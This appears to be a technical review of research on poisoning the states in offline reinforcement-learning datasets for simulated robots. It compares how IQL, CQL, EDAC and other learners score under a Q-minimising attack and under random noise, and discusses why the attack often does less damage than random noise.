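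How much a longer history helps depends on the task. Xu and colleagues found that longer histories improved results in Kitchen, a set of D4RL tasks in which a robot arm operates kitchen appliances, but did not help in the same way on Hopper and the other simulated robots, where the network depended more on the return-to-go. If the network withstands altered states on these robots, its longer memory may not be the main reason.

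### Training states that the robot never meets

Altered states can do harm even if their Q-values are accurate, because the policy learns from a dataset in which 30% of the states are false and then runs in a simulator in which every state is real. Yang and colleagues suggest that this additional distribution shift made state attacks the hardest for their robust method, and Xu and colleagues give the same explanation for their method's decline at high corruption rates. Neither group tested the explanation separately. Yang and colleagues proposed it for random state noise, so the shift is not specific to the Q-minimising attack, although an attacker who pushes states towards low values may make it worse.

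Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe how missing data can lead to errors in value. They use the concentrability coefficient, C, which compares how often a policy visits each state-action pair with how often the pair occurs in the data, and takes the largest ratio. If a policy spends 2% of its time on something that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 2. The bound they cite is:

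expected loss in Q-value ≤ 2 · R_max · C · e / (1 − γ)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward and e is the critic's error on the data. Poor coverage multiplies an error that would otherwise be small.

An attacker who alters 30% of the records at random thins out every region of the data by about 30%. Even if every altered record counts as lost, C rises by a factor of only 1/0.7, or 1.43. The effect can be larger for sequences. Zhou and colleagues show that the coefficient for a sequence of l steps can be as large as C to the power l, and over ten steps this bound rises by a factor of 1.43 to the power of ten, or about 35. Equivalently, only 2.8% of ten-step sequences contain no altered state. The coefficients only set upper limits on the error, and the actual error can be far smaller.

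For learners that use single records, lost coverage is probably a minor part of the harm. After an attack at c = 0.3, the Hopper dataset still contains 281,400 clean records. If the attack only removed the other records, the learner would have a somewhat smaller dataset of the same quality. Severe damage therefore suggests that the false records mislead the learner. The loss of clean records could matter more on datasets that Xu and colleagues cut to a tenth of their original size.

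In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) offer another explanation for the same attack. They suggest that corrupted data leads training to "sharp minima", where a small change in the network's parameters greatly increases its loss, and that small changes in the input then cause large errors in value. The worked record is compatible with this, because a critic that must output 100 at ŝ and 60 at nearby clean states has to change its output steeply between them.

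Their evidence is indirect. They trained IQL on corrupted data with an optimiser that favours flatter minima, and its scores improved. They also plotted the returns around the trained solutions, and the plot for the new optimiser looked smoother. But both plots come from corrupted data, so they don't show that the corruption caused the sharpness. Their tests of a robust version of IQL on HalfCheetah with random state noise are more informative. The optimiser helped most when they applied it only to the V network, and it lowered the score when they applied it only to the Q-function or only to the policy. This suggests that errors in V are an important part of the damage, at least under random noise.

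### Heavy-tailed targets

False next states have an effect on the targets as a group that a single record can't show. A distribution is heavy-tailed if it produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does. Yang and colleagues measure this with kurtosis:

κ = average of (x − x̄)⁴ / [average of (x − x̄)²]²

In this formula, x is a target and x̄ is the average target. The fourth power gives extreme values a very large influence. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

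They trained IQL for three million steps and calculated the kurtosis from 2,048 samples. For both Hopper and Walker2d, corrupted next states raised the kurtosis well above the clean-data level, while corrupted rewards barely changed the distribution. Higher kurtosis generally went with lower returns, though this is only a correlation across a few datasets. They also found that the Huber loss, which is less sensitive to extreme errors, improved the results under this attack.

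The measured heavy tails suggest that false next states cause small errors in most targets and huge ones in a few. A uniform error of −39.6 would not produce such tails. Suppose the clean targets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If 30% of them fall by 40, the kurtosis drops from 3 to about 2.3, because errors that common widen the whole distribution. If only 2% fall by 100, it rises to about 23. Squared error is a poor choice for heavy-tailed data because one error of 100 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 10.

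The usual implementation of IQL makes the problem worse. It trains two Q-functions and uses the lower of their values to guard against overvaluation. When the targets are heavy-tailed, the lower value is persistently too low, which lowers V and then the next round of targets. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the values kept falling under next-state corruption. A version with a single Q-function did better in that case but worse under most other types of corruption.

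With tuple storage, s does not appear in the target r + γV(s'), so altering s can change the target only by corrupting the learner's V. Heavy tails should therefore be less of a problem under the Q-minimising state attack than under the next-state attack. With trajectory storage, the altered state also appears in the preceding transition's target, so this difference largely disappears.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

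An attacker who wanted to do the most damage would minimise the learner's return directly. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes the general form as two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, the victim trains on the poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker adjusts the data to make the result of that training as bad as possible. For altered states, this becomes:

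min over D̂ of J(Train(D̂)), within the limits set by c and ε

D̂ is the poisoned dataset, Train(D̂) is the policy the learner obtains from it, and J is that policy's return in the real environment. Q_p does not appear in this formula.

In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) solved a problem of this kind for simple learners. The learner estimates the rewards and transitions from the data, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker knows this algorithm, may change only the rewards, and wants the learner to adopt a particular policy while changing the rewards as little as possible.

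One of their examples has two states, A and B. In the clean data, staying put earns 1 and moving to the other state earns 0, so with γ = 0.9 the best policy is to stay, which is worth 10. The attacker wants the learner to move every time, with a Q-value for moving at least 1 higher than for staying. The smallest change that achieves this is to swap the two rewards. Moving forever is then worth 10, and staying once before moving is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

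This is possible because a learner with a small table of states follows rules that the attacker can write as linear equations. The two levels then reduce to a single convex problem, which standard software can solve exactly. Ma and colleagues prove that, for any policy, some change to the rewards can teach it to such a learner. They also treat a linear controller with quadratic costs, but they solve a stricter version of that problem, so the attack they find may change the data more than necessary.

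No such shortcut exists for neural networks. At the speed Yang and colleagues measured for IQL, three million updates take a little over seven hours, so retraining the learner after each of 100 adjustments to the data would take about 30 days. Each run would produce only a score. To learn which way to change the eleven numbers in each of the 120,600 altered Hopper states, the attacker would need to differentiate through the entire training process. Hu and colleagues call their version of the problem intractable for similar reasons. They split it into two stages, first finding a harmful world model and then altering the data so that training moves towards it.

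The Q-minimising attack avoids all of this, but its search doesn't account for anything the learner does afterwards. It can't predict whether IQL will give a record a weight of 100 or almost none, or whether nearby clean records will outweigh its effect. It also can't coordinate the altered records so that many small errors push the policy towards the same mistake.

Hu and colleagues compared their two-stage attack with a similar shortcut, which used PGD to choose next states of low value, on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. The shortcut did less damage than the two-stage attack and made larger changes to the data. This supports the idea that local searches miss edits that would do more harm, but the task is a poor test. In the main results, where each attack altered 10% of the records, random changes lowered the arm's average return from 1,784 to 1,476, while the two-stage attack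 lowered it only to 1,641.

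## How is the attack tested, and how much do standard methods lose?

To measure how much return the robot loses, researchers have to poison a dataset, train a policy on it and run that policy, because the loss can't be calculated from the fall in Q_p. Yang and colleagues did this in 2024 for six standard learners. Xu and colleagues later repeated the test for two of them, BC and CQL, on smaller datasets and additional tasks.

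### The 2024 protocol

Yang and colleagues follow the same steps for every combination of robot and learner:

1. Poison the medium-replay dataset by altering 30% of its states, each by up to one standard deviation per dimension.
2. Train the learner on the poisoned data for three million updates, with 256 records in each.
3. Run the trained policy in a clean simulator for ten episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and convert the average return into a normalised score.
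4. Repeat with four random seeds and average the scores.

Training uses each Hopper record about 1,900 times and each HalfCheetah record about 3,800 times, so the network has many chances to fit the altered records.

The length of training matters because some learners get worse the longer they train on corrupted data. Yang and colleagues observed this decline and suggest that errors accumulate because each target builds on earlier estimates. Stopping early might preserve some of the return, but choosing when to stop would require trial runs in the simulator, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

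Training is also slow, which may be why there are only four seeds. At the speed Yang and colleagues measured on Hopper, one CQL run takes 19 hours. Three robots with four seeds each require twelve runs, which would take more than nine days one after another.

### Estimating the clean scores

Yang and colleagues report average percentage losses but don't list the clean-data scores used to calculate them. BC ignores rewards, so its scores under the reward attack are also its clean scores: 35.8 on HalfCheetah, 16.0 on Walker2d and 19.5 on Hopper.

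*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) lists clean IQL scores of 45, 73 and 95 on the same three datasets. The scores come from earlier experiments with CORL, the software library that Yang and colleagues built their code on.

For the other four learners, a reasonable stand-in is each learner's best score on the same robot across the eight corruption tests by Yang and colleagues. These tests covered a deliberate and a random version of the attack on each of the four parts of a record. Some of these tests did little harm. EDAC, for example, still scored 100.8 on Hopper with random noise in the actions.

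The stand-ins are probably somewhat too low, which would understate the losses, but the losses calculated from them are close to the published percentages. For EDAC, the calculated loss averages 69.9% over the twelve deliberate attacks (four on each robot), and Yang and colleagues report 71.2%. For the other three learners, the two figures differ by about three percentage points or less.

### Scores under the Q-minimising state attack

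The table gives the scores Yang and colleagues report under the attack, with the spread across seeds. The clean score or its stand-in is in brackets. The last column compares the averages over the three robots.

| Learner | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 34.5 ± 1.5 (35.8) | 12.7 ± 5.9 (16.0) | 21.6 ± 7.1 (19.5) | 4% |
| EDAC | 1.1 ± 0.3 (47.4) | 0.0 ± 0.1 (83.2) | 36.2 ± 16.2 (100.8) | 84% |
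| MSG | 1.1 ± 0.2 (52.0) | 2.9 ± 2.7 (25.3) | 16.0 ± 2.8 (37.6) | 83% |
| CQL | 5.0 ± 11.6 (32.6) | 61.8 ± 7.4 (69.4) | 78.0 ± 6.5 (78.0) | 20% |
| SQL | 8.3 ± 0.9 (42.9) | 1.8 ± 1.9 (78.1) | 8.2 ± 4.7 (73.4) | 91% |
| IQL | 32.6 ± 2.7 (45) | 37.7 ± 13.0 (73) | 32.8 ± 6.4 (95) | 52% |

EDAC and MSG, the two ensemble methods, barely outperform a random policy on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. MSG and SQL collapse on the same two robots as EDAC, so the main reason for EDAC's collapse can't be that the attacker's critic is also an EDAC ensemble.

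SQL loses the most. Like IQL, it relies on weighted imitation, which therefore doesn't guarantee protection against this attack.

BC's average score barely drops under the attack, but its clean average is only 23.8, below the 34.4 that IQL still averages after the attack.

CQL has the best average under the state attack, 48.3, although Yang and colleagues single out IQL as the most resilient of the standard methods. Their conclusion draws on all four kinds of attack, and CQL does badly in several of the others. Over the twelve deliberate attacks, IQL averages 33.1 and CQL 26.6. CQL's loss of 20% is also a low estimate. Its Hopper score under the state attack is the highest of its eight Hopper scores, so that score is also the stand-in used to measure the loss, and Hopper shows none.

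### Why the ranking changes between robots

IQL's losses follow a fairly clear pattern, with larger losses on tasks where its value estimates had helped more. In the scores that Houssaini and colleagues list, IQL beats BC on clean data by 9 points on HalfCheetah, 51 on Walker2d and 65 on Hopper. Under the attack, it loses about 12, 35 and 62 points, respectively.

This makes sense if the attack mainly damages the weights that IQL puts on the recorded actions. With useless weights, IQL would roughly copy those actions. On HalfCheetah, copying already gets most of the reward that IQL can get, so the attack can't reduce it much. On Hopper, the log mixes many early failures with a few good episodes, and a learner that can't tell them apart does poorly.

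CQL seems to be fragile on the HalfCheetah dataset whatever the attacker changes, so its results there probably have little to do with altered states. In the same experiments by Yang and colleagues, CQL also scored between −2.3 and −1.6 when the attacker changed actions, rewards or next states. Under the reward attack, every other learner scored at least 35 on HalfCheetah.

On the other two robots, CQL withstands false states but not false next states, scoring 61.8 and 78.0 under the state attack but only 3.9 and 0.6 under the next-state attack. This suggests that on Walker2d and Hopper, the overvaluation that false states cause is largely confined to those states. Yang and colleagues don't examine this, and it wouldn't explain why EDAC and MSG, the other critics that maximise value, fail on Walker2d.

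The robots also differ in how their episodes end. Xu and colleagues count 202 episodes and 202,000 records in the HalfCheetah log, so every episode ran for the full 1,000 steps. Many Hopper and Walker2d episodes ended early, so the attacker's critic was trained on falls that cut off all later reward, and it can assign very low values to postures that resemble them. On HalfCheetah, low values must come from slow or inefficient movement. The same c and ε can therefore produce quite different attacks on different robots, and a ranking on one robot is weak evidence about the ranking on another.

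### What four seeds can establish

The spreads in the table are large enough to make some of the comparisons unreliable. If they are ordinary standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for a mean of four runs extends about 1.6 times the spread in either direction. On Hopper, EDAC scores 36.2, but its true mean could lie anywhere from about 10 to 62. IQL scores 32.8, with a range from about 23 to 43, so these results don't show which of the two is better.

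An average can also differ from the score of every individual run. CQL's average score on HalfCheetah is 5.0, with a spread of 11.6. Three failed runs at −1.7 and one run at 25.1 would produce exactly these figures. CQL's failed runs under the other attacks on HalfCheetah score about −1.7, so a split like this is quite possible. If so, training CQL once on this data would produce either a useless policy or a mediocre one.

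Other conclusions hold up despite the small number of seeds:

- EDAC and MSG collapse on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where their scores are close to zero and vary little.
- CQL is the best of the six on Hopper, 42 points ahead of EDAC.
- IQL beats BC on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the difference between them is within the noise.

These ranges may still understate how much the attack's results vary. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they poisoned a new dataset for each of the four seeds or used the same poisoned dataset for all of them. If they used the same one, the ranges reflect only the randomness in training and evaluation, and not the variation from choosing which records to alter, setting the search's starting points and training the attacker's critic.

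### Smaller datasets and new tasks

Xu and colleagues changed several parts of the protocol at once. They stored the data as trajectories and took the attacker's critic from IQL, but kept c at 0.3 and ε at 1. They trained BC and CQL for one million updates instead of three million, and again averaged results over ten episodes and four seeds.

They also tested the attack on small datasets. For Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah (the "MuJoCo tasks", after the physics simulator), they kept a random 10% of the episodes and poisoned those. They added the three Kitchen tasks, using the full datasets because these were already small, and three tasks from Adroit, in which a simulated robot hand opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. For Adroit they used 1% of an expert's demonstrations, or 50 episodes per task.

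The table shows their results for BC and CQL. BC's clean scores are again its scores under the reward attack, which can't affect BC. No clean scores are available for CQL, so the last column gives its score under the reward attack for comparison.

| Task | Records | BC, clean | BC, state attack | CQL, state attack | CQL, reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (10%) | 20,000 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 31.2 |
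| Hopper (10%) | 32,921 | 19.7 | 19.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Walker2d (10%) | 27,937 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Kitchen, complete | 3,680 | 36.0 | 18.9 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Kitchen, partial | 136,950 | 34.1 | 27.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 136,950 | 38.9 | 24.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Adroit, door (1%) | 10,000 | 76.0 | 71.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Adroit, hammer (1%) | 10,000 | 97.1 | 82.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Adroit, relocate (1%) | 10,000 | 36.1 | 27.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
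| Average | | 38.9 | 31.2 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

BC loses about 20% overall, with losses of 6% on the MuJoCo tasks, 14% on Adroit and 36% on Kitchen. The storage format doesn't affect BC, because BC never uses the next state and the share of false examples is the same either way. The small loss on HalfCheetah is uninformative, because BC learns almost nothing from the 20 episodes there and scores only 2.4 even on clean data.

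The altered states may not be the reason CQL averages only 2.1, far below its strong scores on the full Walker2d and Hopper data. CQL also scores close to zero on eight of the nine tasks under the reward attack. Most likely, it fails on datasets this small, or on demonstrations this narrow, with or without poisoning. HalfCheetah is the only task where CQL clearly learns something under another attack, and its score there with altered states is a third of its score with false rewards. These results therefore can't show how trajectory storage affects CQL, although a false state might well hurt it more when it also enters the preceding target.

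The attack may also be weaker on Kitchen than its settings suggest. Kitchen's rewards are sparse, so the critic's values may vary too little for the search to make much progress. On the smallest Kitchen dataset, the attacker's critic has only 19 episodes to learn from.

### Why the rerun of Robust IQL scored lower

Xu and colleagues also retrained Robust IQL on the full MuJoCo datasets. Robust IQL is a modified version of IQL that Yang and colleagues had proposed as a defence. It scored lower than the original paper reported. The rerun used random corruption, not the Q-minimising attack, but the lower scores matter for any comparison between the two papers.

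Robust IQL's average score over the three robots fell by 20% with random noise in the actions (from 72.7 to 57.8), 14% with random rewards (from 70.5 to 60.4), and 42% with random noise in the states (from 39.4 to 22.7).

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to shorter training. They trained Robust IQL for 1,000 epochs of 1,000 updates each because that was enough for the smaller datasets, while Yang and colleagues trained it for 3,000 epochs. After comparing the learning curves under action noise, Xu and colleagues concluded that the method may need more epochs to converge on the full data.

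Shorter training could plausibly explain the first two drops. Both papers corrupt actions and rewards in the same way, so storage can't have caused those drops. But the relative drop under state noise is more than twice as large, and state noise affects the two storage formats differently. With trajectory storage, a false state also corrupts the preceding record's target. Elsewhere in their paper, Xu and colleagues use this to explain why Robust IQL and another critic-based method are so sensitive to altered states in their tests.

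Both causes probably contribute, but their effects can't be separated using the papers' results. That would require training a single learner on both storage formats, with the same settings and training time. Tuning may also contribute, because Yang and colleagues searched for good Robust IQL settings for each robot and attack.

Even without an attack, BC's scores differ between implementations on Hopper and Walker2d. On Hopper, its clean score is 19.5 for Yang and colleagues, 26.6 for Xu and colleagues and 30 in the list by Houssaini and colleagues. On Walker2d, the three clean scores range from 16.0 to 23.5, while on HalfCheetah all three are about 36. BC's apparent gain of 2.1 points under attack on Hopper and its loss of 3.3 points on Walker2d are small compared with these differences.

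### Settings that the tests leave out

Neither protocol includes image observations. Every state is a list of physical quantities such as angles and velocities, with at most 60 entries (in Kitchen). A camera image has thousands of entries, and a learner usually compresses it before estimating values. An attacker could alter the pixels or the compressed version, and the results on Hopper don't show how much damage either change would do.

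The tests don't use real robots either. The two datasets closest to a practical application cover electricity storage and financial trading, and Xu and colleagues tested only random corruption on them.

Yang and colleagues used only random corruption on the AntMaze tasks. Because the learners were so sensitive to it, the team lowered the corruption rate to 0.2 and the corruption scale for states to 0.3. Even then, IQL scored zero on both of the large mazes with noisy states. A Q-minimising attack could hardly lower a score of zero, so a useful test would need to start with much smaller changes.

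The tests also don't show how the attack's effect depends on the share of poisoned records. Yang and colleagues varied the corruption rate, from 0 to 0.5, only for random corruption on Walker2d, and always ran the Q-minimising attack at a rate of 0.3. Defenders and attackers with limited access would both want to know whether poisoning 1% or 5% of the states is enough. For datasets that include expert demonstrations, Yang and colleagues tested only random corruption, so the Adroit results are the main evidence on how the attack affects high-quality data.

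### What the 2026 benchmarks cover

Newer benchmarks have not filled these gaps. The largest, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones, including IQL and several other offline methods. It is more thorough than the 2024 protocol in some respects, with five training seeds, 20 evaluation episodes per condition and 273 kinds of disturbance.

But Chen and colleagues train each algorithm by its own procedure, which for some methods includes practice in disturbed simulators. They then freeze the policy and test it under disturbances such as false sensor readings, altered actions, changed physics and delays. They do not poison the states in a training set in any of the main experiments, and the library has no method designed for corrupted records. They also found that the disturbance a method was built for does not reliably predict where it performs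 best, so good results in their tests would be poor evidence of resistance to poisoning.

*RoAd-RL* (2026) is a similar library for attacks on reinforcement learning and defences against them. Its building blocks are a policy, an attack, a defence and a metric, but not a training dataset. It measures how performance changes with the size of the disturbance.

Houssaini and colleagues do change the training data, replacing 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with random ones in two tasks from OGBench, a newer collection of offline datasets. Their method does best at every level on a task with a robot arm and a cube. On an AntMaze task, it does best only at 40%, and an older method leads at 20% and 30%.

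However, they replace the actions while collecting the data, so the simulated robot carries out the random action and the log records what really followed. The dataset contains more bad decisions, but its records are accurate. The Q-minimising state attack leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged and falsifies the recorded states. A learner with accurate value estimates could recognise the random actions as poor and ignore them, but false states can corrupt the estimates.

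## Does the attack do more harm than random noise?

Adding random noise to states requires only the standard deviation of each dimension, with no critic or gradients. An attacker who first trains a Q-function should do more damage to justify the extra work, and Yang and colleagues conclude that this attacker does. All seven learners in their main comparison (the six standard ones and Robust IQL) have lower average scores under deliberate corruption than under random corruption. IQL, for example, averages 43.6 under random corruption and 33.1 under deliberate corruption.

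Those averages combine attacks on states, actions, rewards and next states. The table shows each type of attack separately, with the scores from Yang and colleagues averaged over the seven learners and three robots.

| Altered part | Random corruption | Deliberate corruption |
|---|---|---|
| State | 17.8 | 26.1 |
| Action | 56.0 | 28.9 |
| Reward | 41.3 | 44.4 |
| Next state | 20.4 | 14.2 |

Most of the overall fall in score comes from the action attack, which halves the average score, and the rest comes from the next-state attack. The reward results don't test guidance by a critic, because neither version of the reward attack uses one. The random version draws a new reward between −30 and 30, and the deliberate version reverses the sign of the old one. When states are altered, the learners score higher under the Q-minimising attack than under random noise with the same limits, which is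 the opposite of the general conclusion.

### States alone, learner by learner

The next table gives each learner's averages when only the states are altered. The ε = 1 columns cover all three robots, but the ε = 2 columns cover only Walker2d and Hopper, because Yang and colleagues tested the larger scale only on those two. The ε = 1 and ε = 2 averages therefore aren't directly comparable.

| Learner | Noise, ε = 1 | Attack, ε = 1 | Noise, ε = 2 | Attack, ε = 2 |
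|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 21.5 | 22.9 | 16.9 | 15.0 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 |
| MSG | 2.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 48.3 | 20.9 | 58.0 |
| SQL | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 34.4 | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| Robust IQL | 39.4 | 52.2 | 53.1 | 64.3 |

At ε = 1, all seven algorithms score higher under the attack than under random noise. For BC and IQL, the difference is about one point, well within run-to-run variation. Random noise already reduces the scores of EDAC, MSG and SQL to almost nothing, so no attack could lower them much further. CQL and Robust IQL still had room to fall, but surprisingly, both score much higher under the attack.

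Of the 21 combinations of learner and robot, 17 score higher under the attack than under random noise. In six of these, the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages don't overlap, assuming the published spreads are ordinary standard deviations. The largest differences among the six are on Walker2d, where CQL scores 19.4 under noise and 61.8 under the attack, and Robust IQL scores 28.4 and 70.0. These results can't be treated as independent, because different learners may have trained on the same poisoned file.

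The four exceptions are EDAC and CQL on HalfCheetah, where the scores under noise and under the attack are both in single digits, and IQL and Robust IQL on Hopper. IQL scores 52.0 on Hopper under noise and 32.8 under the attack, while Robust IQL scores 62.4 and 50.8. At ε = 1, the intervals overlap in all four cases. IQL's score under noise is especially uncertain, with a spread of 16.6 over four seeds.

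The IQL exception on Hopper is probably real, however, because it recurs at ε = 2. There IQL scores 69.7 ± 7.0 under noise and 44.3 ± 2.9 under the attack, and the intervals no longer overlap. On Walker2d, IQL instead scores lower under noise (27.4) than under the attack (47.0). Its averages under noise and the attack are nearly equal despite these large differences in opposite directions.

Yang and colleagues tuned Robust IQL separately for random and deliberate corruption, so its figures warrant some caution. For altered states, they set the parameter that controls its Huber loss to 0.1 on every robot under noise, but to 1.0 on Walker2d and Hopper under the attack. This change could account for some of its 42-point advantage on Walker2d. But CQL shows an equally large advantage there, and Yang and colleagues describe no separate tuning for it.

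The larger scale also explains why CQL is an exception at ε = 2, where they note that most learners do worse under deliberate corruption than under random noise. CQL scores lower under the action and reward attacks than under noise, but it scores 37 points higher under the state attack, which more than makes up for the losses.

### How many records are altered

All these comparisons use a corruption rate of 0.3. At a lower rate, random noise would leave fragile learners with more score for the attack to reduce, so the comparison would be fairer. The published tests at other rates use only random corruption. On Walker2d, Yang and colleagues found that noise in one state in ten severely damaged the performance of EDAC and MSG. SQL coped reasonably well when they randomly altered all four parts of the records at a rate of 0.1 each, but failed at 0.2.

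Xu and colleagues tested corruption rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on Walker2d. Their robust version of Decision Transformer outperformed the other methods at every rate, although its score dropped when many states were altered. None of these results shows whether the attack does more harm than random noise when the attacker can alter only a few records.

The bound that Yang and colleagues prove for IQL doesn't show whether the attack does more harm than random noise. In this bound, the loss due to corruption grows with √(ζ/N), where N is the number of records and ζ is their total corruption. If each altered record contributes the same amount, raising the corruption rate from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies this term by √3, or about 1.7. Altered states affect ζ only by changing action frequencies, so a false state with a low Q-value adds no more to ζ than any other false state that changes those frequencies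 equally.

### Later experiments

Two later groups ran both versions of the state attack with trajectory storage and an IQL critic. The table shows the average scores they report. Xu and colleagues averaged over nine small datasets, and Liu and colleagues also included the three full MuJoCo datasets.

| Learner | Xu and colleagues, noise | Xu and colleagues, attack | Liu and colleagues, noise | Liu and colleagues, attack |
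|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 27.2 | 31.2 | – | – |
| CQL | 2.8 | 2.1 | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| IQL | – | – | 24.9 | 32.2 |
| Robust IQL | 25.4 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 31.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 46.0 | 48.4 | 45.0 | 46.2 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 53.6 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 51.3 |

In eight of the ten comparisons, the learner again scores higher under the attack than under random noise. In the other two, the difference is less than one point, and in one of those CQL scores close to zero. The evidence in the two halves of the table partly overlaps, because Liu and colleagues' noise scores for Robust IQL and both transformers match those of Xu and colleagues on every task. Liu and colleagues' IQL scores are new, and IQL does 7.3 points better under the attack.

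Results still vary between individual tasks. Liu and colleagues report that Decision Transformer scores 51.3 (spread 14.0) on the full Hopper data under noise and 27.2 (spread 10.1) under the attack. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Decision Transformer was the only learner with a lower average across the three robots under the attack than under noise, and the difference was small (50.2 compared with 51.1).

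IQL's large loss on Hopper did not recur. Liu and colleagues report 47.6 under noise and 51.0 under the attack for the same dataset. They changed both the attacker's critic and the storage format, so either change could explain the difference.

A separate group, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), returned to tuple storage in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. Their method, TRACER, extends Robust IQL by learning a distribution of possible returns for each action and giving less weight to records where that distribution is wide. With altered states, it averages 43.2 under noise and 57.1 under the attack. Most of the difference again comes from Walker2d, where it scores 32.7 under noise and 70.0 under the attack.

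Yang, Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that deliberate attacks do more damage than noise, based on tests in which they altered all four parts of the records at once. In those tests, TRACER averaged 28.5 under random corruption and 20.6 under deliberate corruption, while IQL averaged 20.8 and 15.7. But the deliberate attacks included guided changes to actions and next states, which do more harm than noise on their own, so the result doesn't show that guided changes to states do more harm than random ones.

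When Liu and colleagues altered several parts of the data together, however, random changes harmed most learners more than the attack did. IQL averages 19.0 when states, actions and rewards are random and 33.6 when the attacker chooses them. The comparison is uneven because a random reward between −30 and 30 can be far larger than a normal Hopper reward of about three, whereas the attack reverses a reward's sign and leaves its size unchanged.

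### Where guidance by the critic does help

An attack on next states with the same critic, limits and number of steps does more harm than random noise. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, IQL's average score over the three robots falls from 18.6 with random next states to 9.3 with those chosen by the attack. SQL's falls from 25.0 to 10.7, CQL's from 9.9 to 1.0, and MSG's from 7.2 to slightly below zero. Robust IQL loses 3.6 points. BC never uses the next state, and EDAC scores close to zero in both cases.

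A likely reason is that the learner's target is computed directly from the value of s'. Random noise raises that value in some records and lowers it in others, so the errors partly cancel, while the search pushes every target in the same direction.

By a similar argument, the state attack should also do more harm than random noise. If Q_p is accurate, every altered record teaches the learner to overvalue an action, whereas random noise leads it to overvalue some actions and undervalue others. The scores don't support this prediction, so something must offset the overvaluation or keep it away from the states that matter.

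The result is more puzzling when the data is stored as trajectories, because each altered state is then also the next state of the preceding record. The attack should therefore gain some of the power of the next-state attack, yet Robust IQL still scores higher under it than under random noise in both sets of experiments with this format. The preceding record's target may hardly change, though, if the altered state offers a better action than the recorded one.

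### Did the search stop too early?

The attack might be weak because 100 steps of size 0.01 don't move the states far enough. If the search starts at a random point in the box and barely moves, the result amounts to random noise. If it starts at the recorded state, it leaves that state almost unchanged and does less harm than noise.

The Kitchen tasks offer some support for the second possibility, since their sparse rewards may leave the critic too flat for the search to move states far. Xu and colleagues report that the attacked learner's advantage over the one trained on noisy data is larger on Kitchen than on MuJoCo or Adroit for BC, Robust IQL and both versions of Decision Transformer. BC averages 36.3 on Kitchen without effective corruption, 23.4 under the state attack and 16.8 under noise, as would be expected if the attack moved states only part of the way. For IQL, Liu and colleagues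 report Kitchen averages of 21.1 under noise and 37.9 under the attack.

But when Xu and colleagues used the same search to alter actions on Kitchen, BC averaged 6.2, compared with 22.8 under random noise. A flat critic could therefore explain the state results only if Q_p responds strongly to the action and weakly to the state. That is possible, but nobody has measured it.

EDAC, MSG and SQL all score below 3 on Walker2d under the attack, so the altered states must be harmful. A search that barely left the recorded state therefore can't fully explain the results on the walking robots. The ε = 2 results on Walker2d are ambiguous. Doubling the limits changed the attacked score by less than four points for six of the seven learners, as one would expect if the search had never reached the old limits. But doubling the random noise also made almost no difference for four of the seven.

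### False states in places that don't matter

Another possible explanation is that the search succeeds but optimises the wrong quantity. It finds states where the recorded action is poor, without considering whether the trained robot will visit them or whether a poor action there would lower its score. The lowest values in the Hopper and Walker2d data probably belong to postures from which the robot is about to fall. A good policy avoids these postures, so wrong actions recorded for them may never affect its score. Random noise doesn't favour low-value states, so it leaves more of its false records close to the normal gait, where a wrong action does lower the score.

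The distance a state is moved could have a similar effect, whatever the altered state's value. Uniform noise moves each dimension by half its limit on average, while a search on a steep critic moves each by the full limit. In an eleven-dimensional Hopper state with ε = 1, the typical total distance is therefore 1.9 standard deviations under noise and 3.3 under the attack. False states interfere less with the true ones when they are further away.

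To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose the eleven dimensions were independent and normally distributed, and the attacker altered 30% of the records. Under random noise, a true state would have about 18 false neighbours for every 100 true ones. If every altered state moved to a corner of the box, a true state would have only about three false neighbours per 100 true ones. Real postures are strongly correlated, so the actual numbers will differ, but the example shows that an attack can make larger changes and still mislead the learner less near true states.

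Some of the ε = 2 results fit this explanation. When Yang and colleagues doubled the random noise, IQL's average on Walker2d and Hopper rose from 39.6 to 48.6. CQL's average fell from 31.1 to 20.9, so distance can't explain all of the results.

The attack may also shift many states in the same direction. For example, if Q_p falls when the torso tilts forward, the search will tilt it forward in most of the chosen records. The altered states then form a shifted copy of the data in which similar states are still paired with similar actions. Random noise instead scatters the states, which weakens that relationship.

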